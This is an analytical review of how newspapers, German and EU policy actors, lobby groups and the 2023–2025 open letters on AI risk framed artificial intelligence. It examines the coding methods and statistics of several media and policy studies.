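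Existential risk was not among the four. An article in which a scientist warned of human extinction would have counted as free of risk unless it also used a word such as "privacy" or "racism". The groups of articles give only hints of such warnings. One group, about weapons, has "letter", "ban" and "lethal" among its ten most typical words, presumably because of open letters against autonomous weapons. The largest, with 691 articles, concerns robots in culture. Its typical words include "fiction" and "novel", so many of the dangerous robots it covers were probably fictional. Nguyen and Hekman mapped the 1,098 people who wrote the articles, including Cade Metz, who wrote nearly 200, but did not record whom those writers quoted.

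The only survey of news coverage of existential risk itself is a small, informal British one. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a newspaper database for "existential risk" and AI and got about 200 hits in the British press. The earliest was a *Daily Telegraph* article from October 2007 about a television series by the physicist Michio Kaku. His guests included Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher known for work on existential risk. The article was hardly a warning, since Kaku was looking forward to an age in which scientists could mould nature almost as they wished.

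The phrase "existential risk" gained a regular place in the British press in 2012, when the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They named AI as one of four great threats, alongside climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. Some tabloids called the centre's work "Terminator studies". When the *Sunday Times* quoted Rees that November, he mentioned environmental damage, pandemics and failing computer networks, but not machines turning on people. For some years, Rees and the centre dominated the articles Nerlich found.

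In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote in the *Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They tied their argument to the film *Transcendence*, which had just come out. From 2015 Musk's name appeared more and more often beside those of Rees and Bostrom. Most of these people had become known for work outside AI. One exception was Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the *Independent* article and a well-known AI textbook.

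Many of their warnings, like the company head's remark in the Leeds story, contained no demand. The clearest demands concerned weapons. In 2015 Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and in 2017 Musk and 115 other specialists called for a ban too. Musk also wanted governments to regulate AI before it became dangerous. Rees was more relaxed by September 2022, when he told the *Sunday Telegraph* that people were more likely to suffer from human stupidity than from artificial intelligence.

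Nerlich searched only for the phrase "existential risk" and read these articles without a codebook. The search would miss an article about machines wiping out humanity if it didn't use that phrase. The years 2007 and 2012 therefore date only the use of the phrase. The fear itself was older, at least in the United States, since Fast and Horvitz's workers found some articles about loss of control in US coverage from the 1980s.

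### Six frames in eight newspapers

Zai and colleagues give the fullest account of who said what in these years. They collected 2,594 printed articles that used the full term "artificial intelligence", in English or German, between 14 November 2020 and 17 November 2022, thirteen days before ChatGPT was released. The articles came from one quality paper and one tabloid in each of four countries: the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post* in the United States, the *Guardian* and the *Sun* in Britain, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *Bild* in Germany, and the *Tages-Anzeiger* and *Blick* in Switzerland.

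Eleven trained coders found at least one frame in 1,588 of the articles. The others mentioned AI only in passing, for example in an event listing. For each frame, the coders recorded the speaker and which of six types the frame belonged to. For three of the types, they also recorded whether the frame was for or against AI.

| Frame | Favourable position | Critical position |
|---|---|---|
| Boon and bane | AI will bring a bright new age | AI will escape control, overtake humans or destroy them |
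| Progress | AI helps with everyday problems | People can use AI to do harm |
| Economic consequences | AI brings growth and efficiency | AI costs jobs or makes a country dependent on others |
| Scientific and technical uncertainty | *No positions:* AI is a black box, or does not work well enough yet | |
| Ethics and morality | *No positions:* right and wrong uses, human values, bias | |
| Public accountability | *No positions:* calls for laws, education or self-regulation | |

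Public accountability is the response frame in this scheme, and the other five are mainly diagnostic. The critical side of "boon and bane" comes closest to existential risk, though it also includes vaguer talk of machines becoming superior to people. The critical side of the economic frame combines fears of job losses with fears of dependence on China, and speakers with these different worries may want opposite policies.

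Journalists supplied 62.6 per cent of the frames, economic actors 13.4 per cent, scientists 11.5 per cent and politicians 3.2 per cent. Progress was the most common frame, at 35.5 per cent, followed by scientific and technical uncertainty at 16 per cent, "boon and bane", and economic consequences at 13.1 per cent. Favourable positions were predominant in nearly every group of speakers, but some groups were much more critical than others.

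| Speaker | Frames | "Boon and bane": critical | Economic: critical | Progress: critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 4,280 | 27% of 641 | 21% of 594 | 21% of 1,724 |
| Business | 916 | 13% of 165 | 14% of 169 | 17% of 338 |
| Scientists | 790 | 18% of 118 | 19% of 94 | 27% of 293 |
| Civil society | 586 | 44% of 115 | 44% of 59 | 35% of 190 |
| Politicians | 222 | 10% of 29 | 18% of 44 | 33% of 78 |
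| Military and courts | 47 | 6 of 11 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 9 |

Civil society here means interest groups, ordinary citizens and experts from outside science. This group was clearly more critical of AI than business was. In Zai and colleagues' counts, it took the euphoric side of "boon and bane" 64 times and the apocalyptic side 51 times, although they describe it as more apocalyptic than euphoric. Scientists used the uncertainty frame more than anyone else, in 21 per cent of their contributions. Some presented AI as a breakthrough, for instance in determining the structure of proteins, while others pointed out that it was not yet reliable.

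The few politicians who spoke sounded rather like company heads. When they used the "boon and bane" frame, they took the euphoric side 26 times out of 29. They used the economic frame in 20 per cent of their contributions, more often than business did. They also used the public-accountability frame, which calls for rules or public responsibility, in 13 per cent of their contributions, compared with 4 per cent for journalists. But politicians spoke so seldom that they account for only 29 of the 301 public-accountability frames, while journalists account for 167, more than half.

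Zai and colleagues call ethics and morality the rarest of the six frames and urge journalists to quote more philosophers and lawyers. However, their breakdown by speaker lists 588 uses of the ethics frame and only 301 of the public accountability frame. Both were much less common than the progress frame.

The apocalyptic position appears 277 times, in 4 per cent of the frames. Journalists supplied 175 of these, civil society 51, scientists and business 21 each, the military and the courts 6 together, and politicians 3. Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that many computer scientists and technologists in the private sector complain of relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots". The counts do not support this complaint, and a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors, which Nielsen cites, found mostly positive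 coverage with an economic slant. However, a count of frames does not measure prominence, and readers may remember a picture of the Terminator above one article longer than a lengthy text about office software.

### Speakers and people who are merely named

Zai and colleagues also analysed the articles with software, which ranked the speakers very differently. In the table below, the columns without journalists show the shares recalculated among the other speakers.

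| Speaker | By hand | By hand, without journalists | By machine | By machine, without journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | – | 14.6% | – |
| Business | 13.4% | 36% | 18.6% | 22% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 31% | 20.8% | 24% |
| Civil society | 8.6% | 23% | about 7% | 8% |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 9% | 32.8% | 38% |
| Military and courts | 0.7% | 2% | 6.2% | 7% |

The software picked out names that were the subject of a sentence, and two of the researchers sorted them into types of actor. A search then counted how often each type appeared in each article, whether or not the person named had expressed a view about AI.

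Suppose an article reports that Anna Reed, the technology minister, opened a laboratory where a chemist said that AI had halved the time needed to test a drug. A human coder records one frame, progress, with a scientist as the speaker. The software finds Anna Reed's name and counts her as a politician. It misses the chemist, whom the article doesn't name, and the journalist, who may spend three paragraphs explaining what AI will do for medicine without using "I". This method favors politicians most because reporters nearly always give their names and titles.

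The software's low count of journalists explains only part of the gap. Even with journalists excluded from both counts, politicians' share is more than four times as large in the software's count as in the hand count. Zai and colleagues report that a statistical test found no significant link between the method and the mix of actors (p = 0.22). But the test statistic they print, 56.2 with seven degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value far below 0.001, so the test is not evidence that the two methods agree.

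The software was also unreliable at identifying positions. It grouped words into 100 topics, each with a positive, neutral or negative tone, and the researchers matched the topics to frames. Within the progress frame, this method found more critical than favourable coverage, the reverse of what the coders found. An article about software that spots tumours early contains words like "cancer" and "death", so a program that scores words without following the argument can easily classify good news as negative.

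The same articles can therefore support the claim that journalists, business or politicians dominate the AI debate, and the right figure depends on the question. The 62.6 per cent for journalists is the relevant figure for readers who want to know where their picture of AI came from. The column without journalists is closer to what Ferree measured in the abortion debate, counting only people and organisations that the papers quoted or paraphrased. In that column, business comes first with 36 per cent, near the third that Brennen and Nielsen found in Britain, though scientists have a much larger share than they did there. The machine's 32.8 per cent for politicians is more a measure of how often the papers named them. Brennen and colleagues searched for scholars' names in a similar way, so some of the famous scientists in their data may owe part of their score to articles in which they said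 nothing.

Even the hand coding has gaps that matter for politics. Zai and colleagues pooled their four countries, so their results cannot show whether German papers gave parties more of a voice than American ones did, as their reading of earlier research suggests. The 3.2 per cent could be an average of quite different national figures. They also did not code whom the speakers were addressing. Calls for regulation, for better teaching in schools and for companies to police themselves all went into the public-accountability frame, so the data do not show which institutions the speakers wanted to act.

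## How parties, ministries and lobbies in Germany and the European Union defined the problem

Politicians supplied only about 3 per cent of the frames in the newspapers that Zai and colleagues coded. But politicians can also speak in parliament, and companies and interest groups can write to a government directly, without a journalist quoting them. *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem* (Lemke, Trein and Varone, 2024) compares what German parties, ministries, lobbies and scientists said about AI in parliament, in a government consultation and in the press. The data run from November 2017 to November 2019, covering the year before and the year after the federal government's first national AI strategy, and end three years before ChatGPT was released.

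### Three venues and one list of issues

| Venue | Documents | Statements coded by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Federal parliament | 356 contributions to debates | 2,081 |
| Government consultation | 817 comments | 3,762 |
| Two quality newspapers | 2,865 articles | 578, from 281 of the articles |
| Total | 4,038 | 6,421 |

The two newspapers, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, account for 71 per cent of the documents but 9 per cent of the 6,421 statements. The consultation, in which organisations wrote to the government at its request, accounts for 59 per cent of the statements.

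Lemke and colleagues used software to count words from each policy field in all 4,038 documents. For the hand coding, they recorded the speaker's name, organisation and organisation type, the date, and the policy issue the speaker linked to AI. They took the list of issues from the Comparative Agendas Project, an international scheme that divides politics into fields such as health, labour and civil rights.

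The listed variables do not include the speaker's opinion of AI, the addressee or the beneficiary. A trade unionist who says AI will eliminate call-centre jobs and an employer who says it will create better jobs would both get the code "labour". "Defining the problem" here means choosing the policy field in which AI belongs, which is only part of diagnostic framing. A list of policy fields also has no obvious category for a warning of human extinction, which would probably go under technology.

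The researchers used the coded statements to build networks that connect actors to issues, rather than to each other as congruence networks do. They counted each issue once per actor per document, however often the actor raised it. In the parliamentary and newspaper networks, they also adjusted the ties for how active each actor was, since big parties get more speaking time and reporters contact some people more than others. They then used software to identify the "backbone", the strong ties that hold the network together.

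Most actors treated AI as technology policy, by which Lemke and colleagues mean mainly innovation, and linked it to government operations, international cooperation and macroeconomics. Consumer protection, labour and education were less prominent. Lemke and colleagues conclude that actors cared more about innovation than about civil rights, but their topic categories support this only loosely. According to a summary of the consultation results on reframe[Tech], a German project on technology and the common good, "government operations" includes the governance of AI. A demand for strict rules on algorithms could therefore be counted under government operations, or under technology, along with demands for research money.

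### Parties in parliament

All six party groups had strong ties to technology and to domestic commerce, roughly the field of business policy. Their other strong ties differed.

| Party | Role | Other strong ties |
|---|---|---|
| Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) | Government | Education, international affairs, macroeconomics |
| Social Democrats (SPD) | Government | Labour, education |
| Liberals (FDP) | Opposition | Government operations, education, health |
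| Greens | Opposition | Environment, transport, international affairs |
| The Left (Die Linke) | Opposition | Civil rights, social welfare |
| Alternative for Germany (AfD) | Opposition | Law and crime, civil rights, foreign trade |

Political scientists say a party "owns" an issue when voters associate the issue with that party and trust the party to handle it. Lemke and colleagues expected opposition parties to link AI to the issues they own, and found that they did. They expected governing parties to follow the national strategy, and found that the two coalition parties linked technology most strongly to education and domestic commerce, as the strategy does.

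The second finding is hard to interpret because the coalition wrote the strategy. The Social Democrats' link to labour could reflect loyalty to a document that the labour ministry helped to draft, or it could reflect concerns that a workers' party would have raised without any strategy. Government and opposition parties were also less clearly divided than the summary suggests. The Liberals, in opposition, shared the topic of education with both governing parties, and the Greens shared international affairs with the Christian Democrats.

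The Left and the AfD both had strong ties to civil rights, though it is unlikely that they meant the same thing by it.

### Ministries in the newspapers

The press was the only source in which Lemke and colleagues could observe all the ministries. There, the health ministry talked only about health and the transport ministry only about transport, while the justice ministry talked mostly about civil rights. The chancellery and the ministries for labour and for economic affairs linked technology to several other fields. Lemke and colleagues had expected this of the two ministries because both had led the drafting of the strategy. The ministry for education and research had also led the drafting, but it talked mostly about macroeconomics.

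This part of the study has the least data, since its 578 statements are spread across all the ministries, parties, firms and scientists in the press. Journalists also influence the result. A reporter writing about software that analyses X-rays will ask the health ministry about health, so the ministry's concerns may look narrower in print than they were in its own meetings.

The division of labour was partly deliberate, because the coalition had decided that each ministry would handle the digital matters within its existing responsibilities. The Liberals and the Greens wanted a separate digital ministry to coordinate this work.

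### Who answered the consultation

In 2018 the German government asked for comments on its planned AI strategy under twelve headings it had set. According to reframe[Tech], 91 organisations replied. Of these, 45 were companies or business groups, and together with scientific organisations they made up more than two-thirds of the total. Only seven were public interest groups, a category that included the German trade union federation and the services union ver.di as well as consumer and environmental organisations.

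In the network, firms, business groups and scientists all had strong ties to technology, domestic commerce and government operations. Firms and business groups also stressed education, particularly the training of AI specialists. Lemke and colleagues describe this as neo-corporatism, the German practice of making economic policy through standing negotiations between the state and organised interests. Scientists fit into this business alliance because those taking part included universities, the Fraunhofer Society and the German Aerospace Centre, all of which do research that a government strategy might fund.

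The ties to labour policy are stranger, because business groups and scientists had strong ones and the category that contained the unions did not. This probably reflects how the ties were counted more than the unions' interests. Lemke and colleagues adjusted the other two networks for activity but not the consultation network, reasoning that every organisation was free to take part and to write as much as the form allowed. If each of the 45 business organisations and each of the seven public interest groups had mentioned labour once, the business tie would have had a weight of 45 and the public interest tie a weight of 7. The network is good evidence that more business organisations took part, but much weaker evidence that business cared more about any particular issue.

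Lemke and colleagues suggest that firms probably chose the consultation over the newspapers, which are thought to suit citizens' groups better, but they acknowledge in a note that they lack the data to test this. The press studies give some reason to doubt it. Business was the largest group of speakers after journalists in Zai and colleagues' hand coding, so firms may have used both the consultation and the press.

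### Weak steering or a broad subject?

Lemke and colleagues interpret these results using the political scientist Jonathan Lewallen's idea of "problem-definition uncertainty", which arises early in the politics of a new subject, when the subject has upset old definitions of problems and the new ones are still unclear. This uncertainty matters because the definition helps decide who is in charge. If facial recognition is a policing issue, the interior ministry will expect to write the rules, but if it is a civil rights issue, the justice ministry has a claim. A government reduces the uncertainty by steering the agenda towards a shared definition while letting others contribute, which Lemke and colleagues call "robust politicization". They found little evidence of this in Germany and describe the debate as highly fragmented.

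A simpler explanation for the spread of issues is that AI affects many fields. Lemke and colleagues themselves contrast it with nuclear power, which they say a state can handle within energy and environment policy. Even a government that fully controlled the AI debate would have to discuss hospitals, schools and factories. If breadth explains the spread, the government's own strategy should cover issues as widely as the rest of the debate does, and other participants should have priorities similar to the government's. Their priorities should differ if the cause is weak government steering. Two sets of figures in the article's endnotes help to distinguish the two explanations.

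| | Spread of attention (Shannon's H) | Correlation with the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy | 2.43 | – |
| Consultation | 2.31 | 0.90 |
| Newspapers | 2.44 | 0.77 |
| Parliament | 2.46 | 0.51 |

Shannon's H measures how evenly attention is spread across the issues in a text. If *p* is an issue's share of attention, H is the sum of −*p* × ln *p* over all the issues. It is zero when a text covers only one issue and rises as attention spreads. A text that covered 11 issues equally would score ln 11, or about 2.40. Assuming that Lemke and colleagues used natural logarithms, as is usual, the strategy and the debates in parliament and the press each scored about the same as a text that covered 11 or 12 issues equally. The consultation scored about the same as one that covered 10 equally.

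The government's strategy was as broad as the debates it supposedly failed to control, so the breadth of those debates can't by itself be a sign that the government steered them weakly.

The correlations compare how much attention each issue received in the strategy and in each venue, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The consultation's 0.90 is high but not very informative, because the government had set the headings under which people replied. Newspapers were not bound by those headings, and their 0.77 is still a fairly close match. The government may have steered the press, or officials and reporters may have been responding to the same events. In either case, it is hard to say that they were talking past one another.

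The figure for parliament, 0.51, is the best evidence that the government steered the debate weakly. Timing cannot explain the gap between parliament and the newspapers, since both sets of data cover the same two years. Opposition can explain at least some of it, because parties outside the coalition have good reason to raise what the government's plan leaves out, and they would do the same in a debate on pensions. Showing that the German government had unusually little control over the AI debate would require the same figures for another broad subject, which the study does not have.

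The networks also cannot show whether the ministries were in conflict, because Lemke and colleagues coded issues and not positions. Fragmentation would be a serious problem if the interior and justice ministries gave opposite answers about facial recognition. If a health minister talks about AI in hospitals while a transport minister talks about driverless cars, that is no evidence of conflict, but the two situations would look alike in the data.

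They report that the agendas of parliament and the newspapers grew more alike in the year after the government adopted the strategy. A stronger test would measure whether both moved towards the strategy, because two venues can converge on something the government never wanted. They also cite earlier research reporting that Germany and other governments successfully pushed for risk-based AI rules at the European level, which a divided debate at home evidently did not prevent. On balance, the breadth of the subject seems to explain most of what they call fragmentation, with parliament as a partial exception.

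### Risk language in the European Union

The debate in the European Union centred on one bill, the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI, puts duties on those who build or use systems in high-risk areas such as education and law enforcement, and leaves low-risk uses such as spam filters mostly unregulated. The Commission held a public consultation before proposing it. Civil society favoured strict rules and technology companies wanted to avoid excessive ones, according to *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act*, a study of Spanish press coverage.

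ChatGPT appeared while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. In *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) used software analysis and close reading to study how talk of risk shifted in EU policy documents and media articles around these two events. They found an emphasis on cybersecurity, the uneven distribution of computing power between regions, education and AI literacy, and what happens when risks occur at scale.

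These risks call for different responses. If the danger is that Europe has too few data centres, the obvious remedy is to build more, and a speaker who warns of it wants more AI. A rise in "risk" language in Brussels is therefore a poor measure of demand for regulation.

Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found much less change in the narratives in European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024. These stayed largely the same through the release of ChatGPT and the adoption of the AI Act. They presented AI as something that politics can govern, included calls for coordinated regulation, and cast actors as heroes and beneficiaries. CAIS, a German institute for internet research (not the Center for AI Safety), summarises the study in *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

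The two results can both be right. Kajava and colleagues looked at which risks people discussed, while Goldmann and Plümer looked at the kind of story people told, and people can tell the same kind of story about a new risk. A parliamentarian who believed in 2020 that coordinated rules would protect citizens from biased software could say in 2023 that they would protect citizens from cyberattacks. The sources also differ. Kajava and colleagues included the media, which can change subject quickly, whereas a parliament halfway through a bill has committed to a view of the problem.

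*When Politicians Talk AI*, which compares parliamentary debates in the EU, the United States, Singapore and Switzerland, finds that the amount of discussion rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT's release, driven mostly by concerns about ethics and regulation. The EU debates focused on ethical governance, while the focus in the German data was on innovation. This contrast may come from differences in the dates covered and in how statements were categorised, because the German data end in 2019 and sort statements by policy field.

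### Counting the lobbyists' arguments

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organisations that monitor lobbying, reported that large technology companies had pressed the European Commission to weaken the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act and had enjoyed "structural advantages from early on", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*.

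In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to count such tactics and the arguments that go with them. They define capture as an industry bending regulation, or public debate about it, to its own benefit. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and political donations to hyping technologies, and coded 100 news articles. They took 25 of the articles from a pool collected by researchers in the group's discussions. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around international AI summits. Of the Reuters reports, 26 came from October 2023 to February 2024, a period that included the final negotiations on the AI Act, but the search also covered American and British policy.

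The sampled articles contained 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Both counts are small and depend on how the articles were selected.

| Share of articles containing | Articles the researchers had collected (25) | Reuters articles (75) |
|---|---|---|
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
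| "Red tape" | 28% | 11% |
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |

The Reuters column is the more reliable guide to ordinary news coverage. However, its 3 per cent figure for lobbying measures how often Reuters reported on lobbying, and lobbyists do much of their work without reporters present.

The mechanisms were also difficult to code. Two people read each article independently. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the other 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the codes they could not agree on. This made the coding more careful, but another pair of readers might have arrived at a different final list.

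Some of the codes used by Birhane and colleagues include a judgment. When a government repeats an industry argument, they can code it as "government adopting industry framing", a mechanism of capture, whereas political claims analysis would record only that a minister called the rules excessive. They say that their study does not measure how much capture occurs. Their codebook has fields for mechanisms and narratives but not for the speaker, so a complaint about red tape counts the same whether it comes from a company head or a European commissioner, and the totals cannot show which of them made it first.

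## Open letters and signed statements, 2023 to 2025

Two American non-profits organised three prominent open letters or statements about advanced AI between March 2023 and October 2025. People sign such documents so that others will see their names. In a claims file, the entry in the claimant column has to represent every signatory, although most had no part in writing the text.

The first open letter was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4, its most capable model at the time. The institute asked all AI laboratories to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. It also listed seven measures for developers and policymakers to work on, including a dedicated regulator, audits,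 watermarks and liability for harm. It raised concerns ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence that proposed no measures. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

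The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed on 22 October 2025. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
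| Demand | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Make reducing the risk of extinction a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met |
| Addressee | AI laboratories, then governments | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Beneficiary | Society and humanity | Humanity, by implication | Humanity, by implication |
| What AI means | An uncontrolled race that threatens truth, jobs and human control | A possible cause of extinction | Useful tools, but also a race towards something that threatens jobs, freedom, security and survival |
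| Analogies in the text | Human cloning, germline modification, gain-of-function research, eugenics | Pandemics, nuclear war | None |
| Signatories at launch | More than 1,100 | More than 350 | More than 700 |
| Later total | 31,810 on the institute's page | Hundreds | 134,015 on the institute's page |
| Prominent kinds of signatory | Researchers, technology executives | Researchers, heads of leading AI companies | Researchers, religious leaders, politicians, entertainers |
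| Response | No company announced the pause; European legislators asked for a summit | The European Commission's president quoted it and proposed a global panel | No government had imposed a prohibition by the end of 2025 |

The organisers used more analogies in the material accompanying the texts. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. That is a closer precedent for a temporary pause than eugenics is. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) quoted Robert Oppenheimer on the atomic bomb and pointed out that few people had worried about pandemics before COVID-19.

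### Counting the signatures

Organisers first approach influential people and then open the list to anyone, so the totals at launch and the later totals measure different things. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at launch. By that evening the Future of Life Institute was reporting more than 15,000. A later count of 71,390 included 5,000 people who had signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. The growth is evidence of public interest, but very weak evidence that more experts had come to support a ban.

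The March letter's signatories are harder to count. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 on 29 March. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, put the number at over 50,000 less than two months later, well above the 31,810 shown on the institute's page. False or unconfirmed signatures may explain part of the gap. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* noted that the letter leaked before the institute was ready and that some people added the names of others who had not signed. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact.

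Organisers gain the combined reputation of the people who sign. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter "had a potential for public impact" because of who its main signatories were. Signing alongside others also protects people. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called the May statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. The statement's organisers also hoped to make the subject more respectable to discuss, according to their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*.

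The press, however, gives standing to only a few of the signatories. AFP opened its report in 2025 with Prince Harry, the businessman Richard Branson and the political strategist Steve Bannon. A coder who filled Giugni's three spaces for signatories with these names would record no scientist as a claimant, even though Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, had also signed.

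### Why people signed

Few researchers have asked signatories for their reasons. Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), contacted the first hundred signatories of the pause letter whose email addresses were public, and nearly every early signatory at MIT. Of the 143 people they emailed, 37 replied and 21 of those gave interviews.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, another computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line". One signatory had not read the whole letter. But they all thought that companies were developing AI too fast, and none wanted to leave its development entirely to the free market.

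Their fears were mostly about the near future, including misinformation, people growing attached to chatbots, and the power of a few companies. In a shorter version of the study for Communications of the ACM, Struckman and Kupiec report that concern about the scale and speed of job losses was universal. Very few mentioned the environment. A minority, including the software researcher James Koppel, were mainly worried about existential risk. Koppel argued that even a 1 per cent chance of AI eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to build it.

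Struckman and Kupiec write that a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter, but they give no number. Neither of their questionnaires had a rated question about extinction, so this finding must rest on the interviews and written comments. About three-quarters of the people they contacted did not reply, and those who did may have been the most eager to explain how their views differed from the letter's. The thousands who signed later could also have had other reasons. Still, the replies show that signing an existential-risk claim is weak evidence that the signatory fears extinction.

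People who sign a letter may not agree with all of it, which is a problem for discourse networks, because they link actors who agree. Suppose a researcher codes the pause and the seven other measures in the March letter as eight concepts. Any two signatories then have a tie with a weight of 8, including Vardi and Baeza-Yates, who rejected much of what they signed. Letters also produce so many ties that they obscure the rest of the network. The 350 signatories of the May statement alone produce 350 × 349 / 2 = 61,075 ties. It would be safer to enter each letter as one collective actor and code signatories' other statements separately.

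### Who was supposed to act

Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees had three audiences in mind: developers, regulators and the public. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to slow down. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought that the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious" and that they had probably slowed down, though he admitted that nobody could know. Others wanted regulators to pay attention or ordinary people to understand AI better. Someone coding the letter from its text alone would record laboratories and governments as its audiences, but not the public.

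The laboratories did not pause as the institute had asked. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune reported the letter's launch. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", Fortune (2023) reported in May.

Politicians were more responsive, though they took up the parts that suited their existing work. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act noted the letter in one of their own, which called for preliminary rules on powerful general-purpose AI (European Parliament, 2023). They also asked President Joe Biden and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to convene a summit, The Jerusalem Post reported. They shared some of the institute's concerns but not its "more alarmist statements", according to Fox News. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture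 body, responded by urging governments to adopt ethical principles for AI that, according to Communications of the ACM, it had been developing since 2018.

The May statement is even more open to interpretation because its text has no addressee. Hendrycks told Roose that the Center for AI Safety had kept it short to unite experts who disagreed about the risks and the remedies, and that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. In the press release, Hendrycks called on the AI industry and governments to confront the risk. A coder who used the release to record the statement's addressee would attribute to the signatories an appeal they did not sign.

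In September 2023, von der Leyen cited the warning in her annual speech to the European Parliament and called for a global panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts, modelled on the United Nations climate panel (ANSA, 2023). The signatories had not asked for a panel, but their statement was useful to her partly because it was compatible with one.

The 2025 demand was much more definite, since a prohibition implies that someone with legal power will impose it. But signatories still interpreted it differently. One described it in Asia Times as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Another, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but merely a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Both descriptions fit the text, which would forbid superintelligence until the two conditions are met.

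In 2024 OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and about 300 others also signed an open letter, "Build AI for a Better Future", which called "on everyone" to build and use AI to improve people's lives. VentureBeat found few specifics in it. Because the letter addresses everyone, it is hard to tell whether anyone has failed to do what it asks.

### The counter-statements of 2023

Within days of the pause letter, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published a reply by the AI ethics researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The Future of Life Institute had cited that paper in the first footnote of its letter as evidence that AI could pose profound risks to humanity. The researchers objected that the letter directed attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from companies that were exploiting workers and taking other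 people's data.

The DAIR writers called for regulation that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and would hold them accountable for what their products generate. They were therefore addressing government and criticising companies. They partly agreed with the Future of Life Institute, which also wanted regulators and whose proposal for watermarks they endorsed. Both groups also thought that unelected technology leaders should not make the decisions.

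The DAIR writers named very different beneficiaries: immigrants facing "digital border walls", women forced to wear certain clothing, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills. They wanted these people to have a say in the debate and so become claimants as well as beneficiaries, which "humanity" as a whole is too large to do.

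In June, more than 150 researchers and policy specialists signed a statement through the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. According to VentureBeat, they called on policymakers to make full use of existing tools against the harms of AI, such as biased algorithms that deny people healthcare. Both critics of the industry and people working in it signed, including Timnit Gebru, DAIR's founder, and researchers at Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, also signed, and publicly shared a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both needed urgent attention.

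Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* endorsed the DAIR reply and was blunter about who it was addressing. It called on government to protect people's rights through enforceable rules and opposed letting the industry set the values for future systems.

Whether extinction warnings distract from such harms, or serve the companies, is a separate dispute, but one criticism of the letters affects how to code them. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts that researchers including Meredith Whittaker pointed out that some of the main signatories were asking others for a pause that the companies they ran could have carried out themselves. A file with separate columns for claimant and addressee will show this overlap only if the letter names its addressee. The heads of the leading companies signed the May statement, which does not name one.

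*Measuring the Machine* also cites a survey in which 59 per cent of 2,407 paid American respondents supported "the Pause letters", a label it applies to both of the 2023 texts. The figure is difficult to use because someone can want governments to take extinction seriously and still think a six-month pause is a bad idea.

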